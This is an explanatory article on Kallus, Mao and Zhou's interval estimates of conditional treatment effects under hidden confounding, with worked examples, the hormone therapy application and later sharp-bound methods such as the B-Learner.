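# Kallus, Mao and Zhou's interval estimates of treatment effects under hidden confounding

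## Why hidden confounding calls for a range of effects

Analysts in medicine and public policy often have no randomized trial, so they estimate a treatment's effect from records of what doctors, patients or officials chose to do. These estimates can be wrong when the records omit something that influenced both the choice and the outcome. In *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2019), Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou proposed a method that gives a range instead of a single number. For people with given characteristics, it computes lower and upper limits on the average effect, and the range widens as the analyst allows for more hidden influence. The paper appeared at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, and applied the method mainly to records of hormone replacement therapy.

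### Potential outcomes and misleading comparisons

Take right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart of a critically ill patient to measure pressures there. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies within thirty days and 0 otherwise, so that Y is a loss and lower is better. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the catheter, and Y(0), what would happen without it. Only one of the two ever comes to light. Write x for the characteristics in the patient's record, such as age and diagnosis. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average difference among patients who share those characteristics:

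τ(x) = E( Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x )

A CATE of −0.10 means that, of every hundred patients with record x, ten fewer would die if all hundred got the catheter than if none did.

Nobody can observe both terms of that difference in one person, so analysts compare different people. They take the death rate among catheterized patients with record x and subtract the death rate among the other patients with record x. The result equals the CATE if treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption called unconfoundedness. A trial satisfies this assumption by assigning treatment at random. Kallus and colleagues argue that it is almost always false to some degree in observational data, because health records often lack things that drive treatment choices, such as a doctor's impression of how severe a case is. Analysts also can't verify the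 assumption from the data.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 patients have the same record x, half of them are sicker than the record shows, and doctors catheterize the sicker ones more often.

| Unrecorded severity | Patients | Catheterized | Risk of death with catheter | Risk of death without |
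|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 150 | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Less sick | 150 | 50 | 10% | 20% |

The catheter lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both rows, so the CATE is −0.10. But 55 of the 150 catheterized patients die (50 of the sicker and 5 of the less sick), or 36.7 percent. Of the 150 others, 50 die (30 of the sicker and 20 of the less sick), or 33.3 percent. An analyst who sees only x would get the sign wrong and conclude that the catheter raises mortality by 3.3 points.

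Three million patients in the same proportions would give the same two death rates, only measured more precisely. The same records would also arise if severity played no part in the choice and the catheter really did kill 3.3 more patients per hundred, so no sample, however large, can distinguish that case from the one in the table.

Reversals like this seem to have happened in practice. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, give the example of beta carotene. A 1990 review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that carotenoids in the diet reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18 percent more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 36 percent). Eating carotenoids in food is not quite the same treatment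 as taking a trial dose, but Zhao and colleagues think confounding is the most probable reason for the disagreement, because people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

### The effect on a group and the effect on a person

The CATE is an average over everyone who shares x, and it can differ greatly from the effect on any one of them. Suppose half of the patients with a given record would die if all of them got the catheter, and half would die if none did. The CATE is then zero, but the catheter might change nobody's outcome, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. Even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish these cases, because it shows only one outcome per patient.

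Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how much one can learn about the fraction of people a treatment harms when there is no hidden confounding. Suppose a trial had established the true averages for the 300 patients above, with 30 percent dying with the catheter and 40 percent without it. By his formula, restated for losses, the share who would die with the catheter but survive without it could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent. Even true averages don't determine each person's effect, so "individual-level" in the title of the 2019 paper means "for people with these characteristics". Two papers from 2021 do give intervals for one person's own effect under hidden confounding. Yin, Shi and colleagues, in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, and Jin, Ren and Candès, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, use conformal inference, a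 technique for building prediction intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability.

### From Cornfield to the marginal sensitivity model

When the data cannot determine an effect, an analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it began in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer, so such a gene could explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

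Suppose smoking does nothing and only carriers of the gene get cancer. Each group's cancer rate is then proportional to its share of carriers, so a ninefold difference in rates requires a ninefold difference in shares. If some non-carriers also get cancer, the two rates move closer together, and the shares must differ by even more. Cornfield and his co-authors knew of no factor that strong. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that geneticists later found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, but two copies of the variant raise the odds of cancer at a fixed level of smoking by a factor of only 1.7.

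However, hidden confounding can sometimes explain even a large association. Zhang and Small compare the smoking example with a 1976 study in which 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived for about 210 days on average, against about 50 days for 1,000 similar patients who did not. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, hidden factors would have had to account for 100 days of survival. They probably did, because the comparison left out the stage of the disease and there were signs that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier. Later randomized trials found no effect. The plausible strength of a hidden confounder depends on what the analyst has already recorded.

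Cornfield's argument applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and ignores sampling error. Starting in 1987, Paul Rosenbaum removed both restrictions for matched studies, in which researchers group treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics. His model limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same x. If p is a person's probability of treatment, their odds are p/(1 − p).

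*A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores* (Tan, 2006) introduced the variant that Kallus and colleagues use, now called the marginal sensitivity model. The model uses two probabilities. The nominal propensity, e(x), is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics, and it can be calculated from the data. In the invented example, doctors catheterized 150 of 300 patients, so e(x) is 0.5. The complete propensity, e(x, y), also conditions on a potential outcome. Of the 300 patients, 90 would die if catheterized, and doctors catheterized 55 of them, which gives a complete propensity of 0.61. An analyst could not calculate that figure from the records, because nobody knows which of the uncatheterized patients are the other 35.

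Tan's model assumes that the odds under the two propensities differ by at most a factor Γ, which is 1 or more:

1/Γ ≤ odds( e(x, y) ) / odds( e(x) ) ≤ Γ

The condition applies to every x and every value y of either potential outcome. When Γ = 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2 and the nominal propensity is 0.5, the nominal odds are 1, so the complete odds lie between 1/2 and 2 and the complete propensity between 1/3 and 2/3. With the same Γ and a nominal propensity of 0.9, the nominal odds are 9, so the complete odds lie between 4.5 and 18, but the complete propensity only between about 0.82 and 0.95. The invented patients satisfy the model for any Γ of about 1.57 or more, because the furthest from even of their complete odds is 55 to 35.

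Γ limits only how strongly treatment can depend on unrecorded factors. The model doesn't limit how strongly a hidden confounder affects the outcome, or require a guess about what the confounder is or what form its influence takes. Tan also gives an equivalent reading: if everyone in a group that shares x were treated, any given outcome would be at most Γ times as common, or as rare, among those actually treated as among the others. In the example, 55 of the 150 catheterized patients die, and 35 of the 150 others would have died with a catheter, so the ratio is again 1.57.

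The same limit is stricter in Rosenbaum's model than in Tan's. Tan compares a person's odds of treatment with the odds for everyone who has record x, while Rosenbaum compares two people with that record. Under Tan's model with Γ = 2 and a nominal propensity of 0.5, two patients with the same record can have treatment probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Their odds are 2 and 1/2, a fourfold difference, so Rosenbaum's model with a limit of 2 would rule that pair out. Zhao and colleagues proved that any pattern of treatment that fits the data and satisfies Rosenbaum's model at some limit also satisfies Tan's at the same limit. The reverse is guaranteed only if Tan's limit is the square root of Rosenbaum's.

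Tan applied the model to the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had right heart catheterization. Tan's survival estimates, adjusted for 75 recorded characteristics, imply thirty-day death rates of 36.0 percent with the catheter and 30.8 percent without it, so the procedure looked harmful. If we combine the extremes Tan reports and ignore sampling error, the average effect on the death rate lies between +0.3 and +10.1 percentage points at Γ = 1.2, so the catheter still looks harmful. At Γ = 1.5, the range is −5.4 to +16.2 points, so the catheter could either reduce or increase deaths. Confounding that strong is easy to imagine if doctors choose the catheter for patients who look sicker than their charts suggest.

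Bounds are valid if they contain every effect compatible with the data and the assumption, but valid bounds can be wider than necessary. For an effect on death rates, "between −100 and +100 points" is valid but useless. Sharp bounds are valid and contain no incompatible values, so they are the most that anyone could learn from unlimited data without assuming more. Tan described his own bounds as conservative, which amounts to valid but possibly too wide. Kallus and colleagues claimed that theirs were sharp, but later work disputes this.

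### What was missing in 2018

When Kallus and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2018, researchers already had many ways to estimate the CATE, including regression trees and other machine-learning methods, but these assumed unconfoundedness. Most sensitivity analyses dropped that assumption but addressed the average effect over a whole population, including Tan's and that of Zhao and colleagues, who added confidence intervals to Tan's model. Tan had left effects on subpopulations to future work, warning that direct estimates would be poor for groups defined by a continuous characteristic or by several characteristics.

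A population average is little help to a doctor deciding about one patient, because it can be close to zero while younger patients benefit and older ones are harmed. In 2018, Kallus and colleagues used Tan's model of hidden confounding to study the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among people with characteristics x. Their method reweights the outcomes of people whose characteristics are close to x and looks for the largest and smallest effects that the weights permitted by Γ can produce. At least one other group, Steve Yadlowsky and co-authors, studied the CATE that year, using Rosenbaum's model.

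## How the range is computed, and what it shows for hormone therapy

Kallus and colleagues use the treated group to work out how high and how low the average outcome could be if everyone with characteristics x got the treatment. They use the untreated group to do the same for the average outcome if none of them got it, and then subtract the second average from the first.

### How much each person counts

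To estimate the average of Y(1), an analyst must use treated people to represent similar untreated people. Suppose people with a certain record and potential outcome have a one-in-three chance of treatment. There are then two untreated people for each treated one, so each treated person should count three times. In general, a treated person's weight w is one over their complete propensity, and the average is the sum of w × Y divided by the sum of w.

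Among the invented catheter patients, doctors catheterized 55 of the 90 who would die with a catheter and 95 of the 210 who would survive with one, so these weights are 90/55 = 1.64 and 210/95 = 2.21. The 55 recorded deaths then count as 90 and the 95 survivors as 210, which gives the true death rate of 30 percent instead of the unweighted 36.7 percent.

No analyst knows the complete propensities, but the marginal sensitivity model limits them. Think of a weight as 1, for the treated person, plus the number of untreated people that this person represents. Without hidden confounding, that number is 1/e − 1, where e is the nominal propensity. The model lets it be up to Γ times larger or smaller, so every weight lies between two values, α and β:

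α = 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ = 1/(Γe) + 1 − 1/Γ

β = 1 + Γ(1/e − 1) = Γ/e + 1 − Γ

With e = 0.5 and Γ = 1.5, each treated person represents themselves plus between two-thirds and one and a half untreated people, so the weight lies between 1.667 and 2.5. If nine in ten people get the treatment, the range shrinks to between 1.07 and 1.17, because there are few untreated people to represent. If only one in ten gets it, the range runs from 7 to 14.5. The same formulas apply to the untreated, with 1 − e in place of e. When nearly everyone with record x gets the same treatment, the average outcome under the other treatment is therefore very uncertain.

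Few people in a dataset have exactly the record x, so the method also borrows from people whose records are close to it. A function called a kernel, K, gives each person more influence the closer they are to x:

average at x = Σ K( (Xᵢ − x)/h ) Wᵢ Yᵢ / Σ K( (Xᵢ − x)/h ) Wᵢ

Here Xᵢ, Wᵢ and Yᵢ are the characteristics, weight and outcome of person i, and the sums run over one treatment group. The kernel can be a bell curve or can count everyone within a fixed distance equally. The bandwidth h determines how quickly a person's influence fades with distance from x. A small h makes the average noisy because few people count toward it, while a large h mixes in people who differ from x. With several characteristics, the method multiplies together one kernel for each, so a person has much influence only if they are close to x on all of them.

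### Finding the extremes with one cut-off

The upper bound for a group is the highest average that any permitted set of weights can produce, and the lower bound is the lowest. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even if each of 100 people could have only the smallest or the largest weight, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

The weighted average rises when an outcome above it gets more weight and falls when an outcome below it does. At the maximum, then, everyone whose outcome is above the average must have their largest weight, β, and everyone below it must have their smallest, α. Kallus and colleagues prove this with linear programming. Instead of trying every combination of weights, an analyst only has to sort the outcomes and find the point at which the weights switch from α to β.

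Five hypothetical treated people, equally close to x, have systolic blood pressures of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 180, and their weights again lie between 1.667 and 2.5.

| Who gets the larger weight | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| All five | 144.0 |
| The highest four | 145.7 |
| The highest three | 146.9 |
| The highest two | 147.5 |
| The highest one | 147.3 |

The average rises and then falls, so the search can stop at the first drop. The upper bound is 147.5, and the two people with the larger weight are the ones whose outcomes are above it. For the lower bound, the analyst gives the larger weights to the lowest outcomes instead, and the result is 140.8.

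The two groups' bounds combine into an interval for the CATE. Its upper end is the highest treated average minus the lowest untreated average, and its lower end is the lowest treated average minus the highest untreated average. When Γ = 1, α and β are equal and the interval shrinks to the ordinary estimate.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented, and the arithmetic is not from Kallus and colleagues. Suppose that half of the people with record x get a treatment, so e = 0.5, and that a bad event happens to 28 percent of the treated and 45 percent of the untreated. If we take these figures at face value, the treatment prevents 17 events per hundred people.

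Let Γ be 1.5, so that α = 1.667 and β = 2.5. With a yes-or-no outcome there is nothing to search for, because the cut-off can only fall between the people who had the event and those who did not. The highest treated average gives the larger weight to the events:

(0.28 × 2.5) / (0.28 × 2.5 + 0.72 × 1.667) = 0.368

Swapping the two weights gives the lowest treated average, 0.206. The untreated averages follow in the same way.

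| | Observed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.28 | 0.206 | 0.368 |
| Untreated | 0.45 | 0.353 | 0.551 |
| Effect | −0.17 | −0.345 | +0.015 |

The treatment might prevent up to 34.5 events per hundred people or cause up to 1.5. The true effect would be at the harmful end of this range if doctors favored healthier patients, so that most people who were going to have the event anyway went untreated. It would be at the beneficial end if doctors favored sicker patients, which would make the treatment look less effective in the records than it is.

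The range first reaches zero when Γ is about 1.45. At Γ = 1.5 it just includes zero, although the narrower bounds in the next section exclude zero at that value. The calculation treats the 28 and 45 percent as exact, so a small sample would add uncertainty.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the true effect. They generated 2,000 people with one recorded characteristic, ranging from −2 to 2, and a hidden yes-or-no factor that pushed everyone's odds of treatment to the limit allowed when Γ is about 2.7. A rule based on an ordinary estimate would have treated everyone between 0 and 1.25, although treatment would have harmed many of them. With Γ set at its true value or higher, the intervals showed that the benefit in that region was uncertain. The simulation favors the method because analysts working with real data don't know the true value of Γ.

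### Effects by age when the records hold much more

Doctors may want a rule based on one or two characteristics even when the records contain dozens. Such a rule is cheaper to apply and easier to understand, and some recorded characteristics may be unavailable for new patients. Kernels also work badly with many characteristics, because few patients are similar in all of them.

Kallus and colleagues also compute an interval for the average effect at each age, which they call the partial CATE. The kernel compares people by age alone, but the nominal propensity, and with it each person's α and β, still depends on everything in the record, because any discarded factor would become a hidden confounder. These intervals tend to be wider, because people of the same age differ in other ways that affect their outcomes.

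They used this version on data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of postmenopausal women that ran a randomized trial of hormone replacement therapy alongside an observational study. Earlier observational research had suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease. According to the 2026 review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, investigators stopped the trial of combined estrogen and progestin in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because it increased cardiovascular events and cancers. The Initiative's observational study had pointed to a benefit, so Kallus and colleagues could use the trial to see where the observational data went wrong.

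Researchers now interpret the trials by women's age and how long after menopause they started treatment. The review *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women* reports a trend toward less coronary disease in women who started within ten years of menopause or before 60, and higher risk in those who started at 70 or later. Guidelines generally advise against starting after 60 to prevent disease. In February 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings of six hormone products. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* reports the same change for three patches in October, and that warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the labels.

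Kallus and colleagues estimated the effect on systolic blood pressure at the end of the study, a proxy for cardiovascular risk, rather than on heart attacks. A negative effect means lower pressure. They used data from 14,266 women in the trial and 2,657 in the observational study, and adjusted the observational data for 30 variables covering demographics, smoking, cardiovascular history and other illnesses.

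The observational study and the trial gave different results about which women benefit. The observational data suggested that the therapy significantly lowered blood pressure in women aged 62 to 73. In the trial, the effect was not significantly different from zero above age 67, and it was negative, meaning lower blood pressure, only for the youngest women. An analyst with only the observational study would have recommended the therapy to many women for whom the trial found no clear benefit.

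When Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to the observational data, the interval included zero for nearly all women at Γ = 1.22. This value allows very little hidden confounding. If a woman's record implies a 50 percent chance of taking hormones, her true chance can be anywhere between about 45 and 55 percent. The researchers concluded that a doctor would probably default to less intervention.

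The intervals correctly cast doubt on the observational result, but this is weak evidence that they can distinguish false benefits from real ones. The interval for any small effect reaches zero at a low Γ, whether or not the effect is real. And a treatment can raise the risk of heart disease without raising blood pressure, so even a trustworthy estimate for blood pressure would not have settled whether women should take hormones.

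### Choosing Γ

A Γ of 1.22 is alarming only if hidden confounding of that strength is plausible. To judge whether it is, Kallus and colleagues used the recorded variables as a benchmark, as Hsu and Small had proposed in 2013. They dropped each variable in turn, re-estimated every woman's propensity, and calculated how much her odds of treatment changed. The largest change was a factor of 1.17, from dropping the variable for smoking one to four cigarettes a day. A hidden confounder only slightly stronger than that could therefore account for the apparent benefit in nearly all of the women.

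The benchmark depends on how the analyst divides up the variables. Dropping the category for one to four cigarettes leaves the other smoking categories in place, so 1.17 doesn't measure the influence of smoking as a whole. A variable can also look unimportant because others in the record carry much of the same information. Kallus and colleagues estimated the propensities by logistic regression, which assumes a particular mathematical form. If that form is wrong, Γ has to cover the resulting error as well as the hidden confounding.

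A more basic objection is that a hidden factor need not resemble the recorded ones. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true strength of confounding can differ arbitrarily from such a benchmark, and no theory connects the two, even with unlimited data. The hormone data are an example, because later researchers traced much of the conflict between the two studies to the time since a woman had started therapy, which is quite unlike a smoking habit. The benchmark is easier to defend as a comparison than as an estimate. A doctor who knows the field can use it to ask whether the records could have missed something as influential as smoking, but the benchmark doesn't provide the answer.

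Analysts can also report how much confounding would overturn the conclusion, as Cornfield did for smoking, instead of choosing a single Γ. In the worked example that threshold is a Γ of 1.45, but readers still need some basis for deciding whether confounding that strong is likely.

#### One limit for everyone

The marginal sensitivity model applies the same Γ to every person, so a few unusual people can raise the value needed. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, simulate a job training program in which unrecorded motivation strongly affects enrollment, but only among people with plenty of time to attend. In the more strongly confounded versions, Γ has to be 19 to cover everyone, although most people's odds of enrolling shift by far less. An analyst who used 19 would get a very wide range.

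Their alternative limits the average strength of confounding. It limits the population average of the squared ratio of the nominal to the complete propensity, so a few people with extreme ratios matter less. The ratio is 1 for everyone when there is no hidden confounding.

Zhang and Zhao compared the usual model with the average-case model on survey data from 1,107 Americans, asking whether eating a lot of fish raises mercury in the blood. Under the usual model, the effect stayed positive up to Γ = 8. But dropping education, income or age changed at least one person's odds of high fish consumption by a factor of more than 8, so a hidden variable as influential as any of these could overturn the conclusion. Under the average-case model, dropping the same variables did not produce enough confounding to overturn it. Zhang and Zhao note that the factor of 8 is approximate, because the usual model's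 limit must also hold for kinds of people not in the sample.

This reply works better for population averages than for the CATE. A limit on average confounding still allows very strong confounding in one small group if there is little elsewhere, so it protects a doctor deciding about patients in that group much less. The original objection is also less serious for the CATE. The interval at x depends only on people close to x, so an analyst could use a larger Γ for groups where confounding is probably strong and a smaller one for the rest. Within each group, however, the limit must still hold for every value of the potential outcome.

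#### A minimum from randomized trials

A trial that measured the same effect can show that a proposed Γ is too small. De Bartolomeis and colleagues start at Γ = 1, compute the range from the observational data, and check whether it is compatible with the trial's estimate, allowing for sampling error in both. If it isn't, they raise Γ until it is. In large samples, they can be 95 percent confident that the true Γ is at least the value at which they stop.

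They applied this to the Women's Health Initiative, with heart disease and stroke as the outcomes. They compared the minimum with the smallest Γ at which the observational range includes zero. If the minimum is larger, there is enough hidden confounding to make the observational conclusion unreliable.

| Outcome | Women included | Γ at which the range includes zero | Minimum Γ from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
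| Coronary heart disease | All, including earlier users | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Coronary heart disease | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | All, including earlier users | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

Restricting the study to women who had not used hormones before removed nearly all of the detectable confounding for heart disease, as expected if time since starting therapy was the hidden factor. Some confounding remained for stroke, which is consistent with other researchers' suspicion that further hidden factors affect that outcome.

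When earlier users are included, both minimums are above the 1.17 that Kallus and colleagues got by dropping variables. The analyses used different outcomes and samples, so the gap may not mean much, but it suggests that the strength of the strongest recorded variable was not a safe upper limit for hidden confounding.

The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics respond to treatment the same way on average in the trial and in the observational study. If they don't, the difference can look like confounding. Because the method compares averages, it can also miss confounding that exaggerates the effect in some groups and understates it in others. When the hidden factor is only weakly related to the outcome, the estimated minimum can be far below the true limit. Confounding could also be much stronger than the minimum among the kinds of patients the trial did not enroll,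 and researchers often turn to observational data to study those patients.

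## Whether the range is as narrow as it could be

Kallus and colleagues proved that their interval converges to a target that contains every possible effect, but this target generally contains impossible effects too. Their result is therefore weaker than their claim that the bounds are sharp, so that in large samples the interval is "neither too wide nor too narrow".

### What Theorem 1 proves

The target interval, given in the paper's Definition 2, runs from the smallest to the largest effect at x that an analyst could get with unlimited data by choosing each weight freely between α and β. By Theorem 1, the computed interval gets arbitrarily close to this target as the sample grows.

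The theorem requires outcomes to be bounded and everyone to have some chance of either treatment, so that no single outcome or weight can dominate. The nominal propensity and the distribution of outcomes must change smoothly with x, because otherwise people near x would reveal little about people at x. The bandwidth h must shrink toward zero as the sample size n grows, but slowly enough that n × h²ᵈ keeps growing, where d is the number of characteristics. When d is large, h must therefore shrink very slowly. With five characteristics, a bandwidth at the limit of this condition only halves when the sample grows a thousandfold.

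The hard part of the proof is that a search for extremes tends to pick weights that look extreme because of chance errors in the sample. With too many candidate weights, these errors might never average out. The cut-off removes this problem because there are only n + 1 places to put it once n people are sorted by outcome. Kallus and colleagues show that the errors shrink for all of these candidates at once.

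### The missing constraint

Definition 2 leaves out a constraint on the weights. The treated people with record x must together represent everyone with that record, so if a share e of everyone with that record got the treatment, the weights of the treated must average 1/e. This adds no assumption, because it follows from the meaning of the propensities, and e can be learned from the data.

Kallus and colleagues limit each weight but do not require the weights to have this average. They wrote that the weights between α and β are "exactly" the ones that agree with the nominal propensity and the sensitivity model, which is true of each weight separately but not of all of them together. The error is easy to miss because the method divides by the sum of the weights, so the result always looks like a proper average. The bounds are still valid because the true weights are always among the candidates.

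The worked example, with e = 0.5 and Γ = 1.5, shows what the constraint changes. The arithmetic is again not from any of the papers. With 100 treated and 100 untreated people, the weights in each group should add up to 200 and average 2.

To get the highest treated average, the 2019 method gives a weight of 2.5 to the 28 treated people who had the event and 1.667 to the other 72. These weights average 1.9, so the 100 treated people represent only 190 people. For the lowest untreated average, the weights average 2.125, so the 100 untreated people represent 212.5.

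Correcting the first figure leaves the 28 events at their weight of 2.5, so they count as 70. The other 72 people must then count as 130 instead of 120, or about 1.81 each, which is within the limits. This lowers the highest treated average from 0.368 to 70/200, or 0.35. The same correction raises the lowest untreated average from 0.353 to 0.375.

| | 2019 method | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
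| Treated | 0.206 to 0.368 | 0.233 to 0.350 |
| Untreated | 0.353 to 0.551 | 0.375 to 0.542 |
| Effect | −0.345 to +0.015 | −0.308 to −0.025 |

With the same data and the same Γ, the new range is about a fifth narrower and excludes zero. It implies that the treatment prevents at least 2.5 events per hundred people, so the analysis now supports using it. Γ would have to reach about 1.61 before the new range included zero, compared with 1.45 for the old range.

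### Cutting at a fixed quantile

Tan noticed constraints of this kind in 2006 but considered it impractical to impose them all, because every possible record adds one. In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, Dorn and Guo (2021) found a simple way to do so. They were correcting Zhao and colleagues' bounds on population averages, which have the same gap, but their solution works separately at each x, so it also applies to the CATE.

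The 2019 method puts the cut-off at the weighted average. Dorn and Guo put it at the Γ/(Γ+1) quantile of the outcomes in the treatment group at x. When Γ is 1.5, this is the 60 percent quantile, so the highest 40 percent of outcomes get a weight of 2.5 and the rest get 1.667. The average weight is then 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1.667 = 2, which is the required value. This cut-off gives the required average for any Γ and e.

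The two cut-offs sometimes select the same people. In the earlier example with five blood pressures, the two people above the weighted average are also the highest 40 percent, so the upper bound of 147.5 was already sharp.

The interval for the effect is sharp only if the highest treated average and the lowest untreated average can occur in the same population. Dorn and Guo proved that under Tan's model they always can. In the worked example, a population with an effect of −0.025 could therefore have produced the data.

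#### How much the constraint matters

Dorn and Guo also showed that the older bounds for a population average can be too wide by an arbitrarily large factor. In their example, one recorded characteristic X follows a bell curve with variance σ², a coin flip decides treatment, and the outcome is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At Γ = 2, the sharp range for the average of Y(1) is about ±0.27, whatever σ is. The older range extends at least 0.27 × √(σ² + 1) in each direction, which is more than three times as far when σ = 3. It includes cases in which people with a high X got the treatment less often than others, although in the data half of the people at every value of X got it.

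Most of this excess comes from averaging over people with different records. If everyone had the same record (σ = 0), the older method would give about ±0.276 instead of ±0.273, a difference of 1 percent. When outcomes follow a bell curve, many are close to the average, and changing their weights hardly moves it. With a yes-or-no outcome, nobody is close to the average, so the constraint makes more difference, as in the worked example. The loss for a CATE based on the whole record can therefore be substantial or negligible, depending on how the outcomes are distributed.

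Dorn and Guo found a small gain when they estimated the effect of union membership on the wages of 668 young American craftsmen and laborers. At Γ = 2, the 90 percent confidence interval from the older method just included zero, while theirs excluded it. They expect larger gains when the recorded characteristics predict the outcome well.

The drawback of the narrower range is that the analyst must estimate the quantiles. In large samples, a wrong estimate can only make the range too wide. In small samples, the confidence intervals can miss the true range too often. In one simulation with 500 people, 90 percent confidence intervals covered the true range 85.4 percent of the time, while the older method's intervals always covered it.

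### Averaging the worst outcomes

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, rewrote the sharp bounds without weights. At a given x, their upper bound for the average of Y(1) amounts to

e × μ + (1 − e) × [ μ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × T ]

Here μ is the average outcome of the treated, and T is the average of the highest 1/(Γ+1) share of their outcomes, which are the worst ones. The first term covers the treated, whose outcomes were recorded. The expression in brackets is the worst average outcome the untreated could have had if treated.

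In the worked example, T is the average outcome among the worst 40 of the 100 treated people. Of these 40, 28 had the event, so T is 28/40 = 0.70. The bracket is 0.28/1.5 + 0.70/3 = 0.42, and the bound is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.35, as before. As Γ grows, T gets more weight and covers fewer, more extreme outcomes. Financial analysts call this tail average conditional value at risk and use it to describe losses in bad scenarios.

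For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula requires only the event rate and the nominal propensity, which analysts estimate anyway. For other outcomes they also need the quantile that marks off the tail. Dorn and colleagues proved that using the wrong quantile can only raise the upper bound, so this mistake alone never makes the range invalid.

### The B-Learner

*B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) turns the formula into a method for estimating sharp bounds on the CATE. Kallus co-wrote the paper, which contradicts his 2019 claim. It describes the earlier method as valid but not sharp outside "knife-edge cases", because the method imposes only some of the implications of Tan's model.

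The B-Learner has two stages. In the first, the analyst estimates the nominal propensity, the quantiles and the worst-case averages in brackets, using any suitable machine-learning method. The analyst splits the data so that each person's estimates come from models fitted to other people, then uses the estimates to compute a substitute outcome for each person. For the upper bound on Y(1), an untreated person's substitute is the estimated worst-case average for people with their record. A treated person's substitute is their own outcome plus a correction that offsets errors in the worst-case averages. The analyst computes substitutes for the lower bound on Y(0) in the same way and subtracts them from those for the upper bound on Y(1). In the second stage, the analyst predicts these differences from the recorded characteristics, and the prediction at x is the upper bound on the CATE.

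The correction makes the method robust to errors in the first stage. Oprescu and colleagues proved that the resulting bias is at most proportional to the error in the propensity times the error in the worst-case average, plus the square of the error in the quantile. If each error is 0.1, both terms are 0.01. If the quantiles are right, the bounds are sharp in large samples as long as either the propensity or the worst-case average is also right. The 2019 method has no comparable guarantee.

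Oprescu and colleagues tested the B-Learner on simulated people with five recorded characteristics, only one of which affected treatment or outcome. They measured how far each method's estimates were from the true sharp upper bound, which they knew, at a Γ of about 2.7. They ran 50 simulations at each sample size from 100 to 12,800. With random forests in both stages, the B-Learner needed only a few hundred people to do about as well as if it had started from the true first-stage quantities. Skipping the correction gave worse results at every sample size.

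The B-Learner performed about as well as the 2019 method when both used kernels, and better when it used kernels in the first stage and a random forest in the second. This is good evidence for a flexible second stage, but weak evidence about the missing constraint. Outcomes at each x followed a bell curve, and with such outcomes Definition 2 overstates the distance from the ordinary estimate to the upper bound by only about 2.5 percent where the nominal propensity is one half, so the differences in accuracy probably came mostly from how the methods smooth the data.

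### What a wide interval can show

If a valid interval excludes zero, the conclusion holds whether or not the interval is sharp. If it includes zero, the data may be compatible with no effect, or the bounds may be too wide. Dorn and Guo warn that, even in large samples, only sharp bounds justify calling a finding sensitive to hidden confounding.

The warning applies to the hormone study. Kallus and colleagues judged the apparent benefit highly sensitive because the interval reached zero at Γ = 1.22. That interval was for the average effect at each age, and conditioning on age alone leaves more constraints unused. The weights should average 1/e among women with the same full record, not only among women of the same age. Because the method doesn't enforce this, it can shift weight between women with different smoking habits or medical histories in ways that contradict the data.

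How much this matters depends on how well the other recorded variables predict blood pressure. Suppose that blood pressure at each age follows the pattern in Dorn and Guo's example, and that the other variables explain a fifth of its variance. The interval would then be about 12 percent too wide, and a result that seemed to fail at Γ = 1.22 would actually fail at about 1.25. If they explained half, the interval would be about 41 percent too wide and the result would fail at about 1.32. This rough calculation is an inference rather than a reanalysis of the data, but it suggests that the finding was somewhat less fragile than it looked, although fairly weak confounding could still have produced it.

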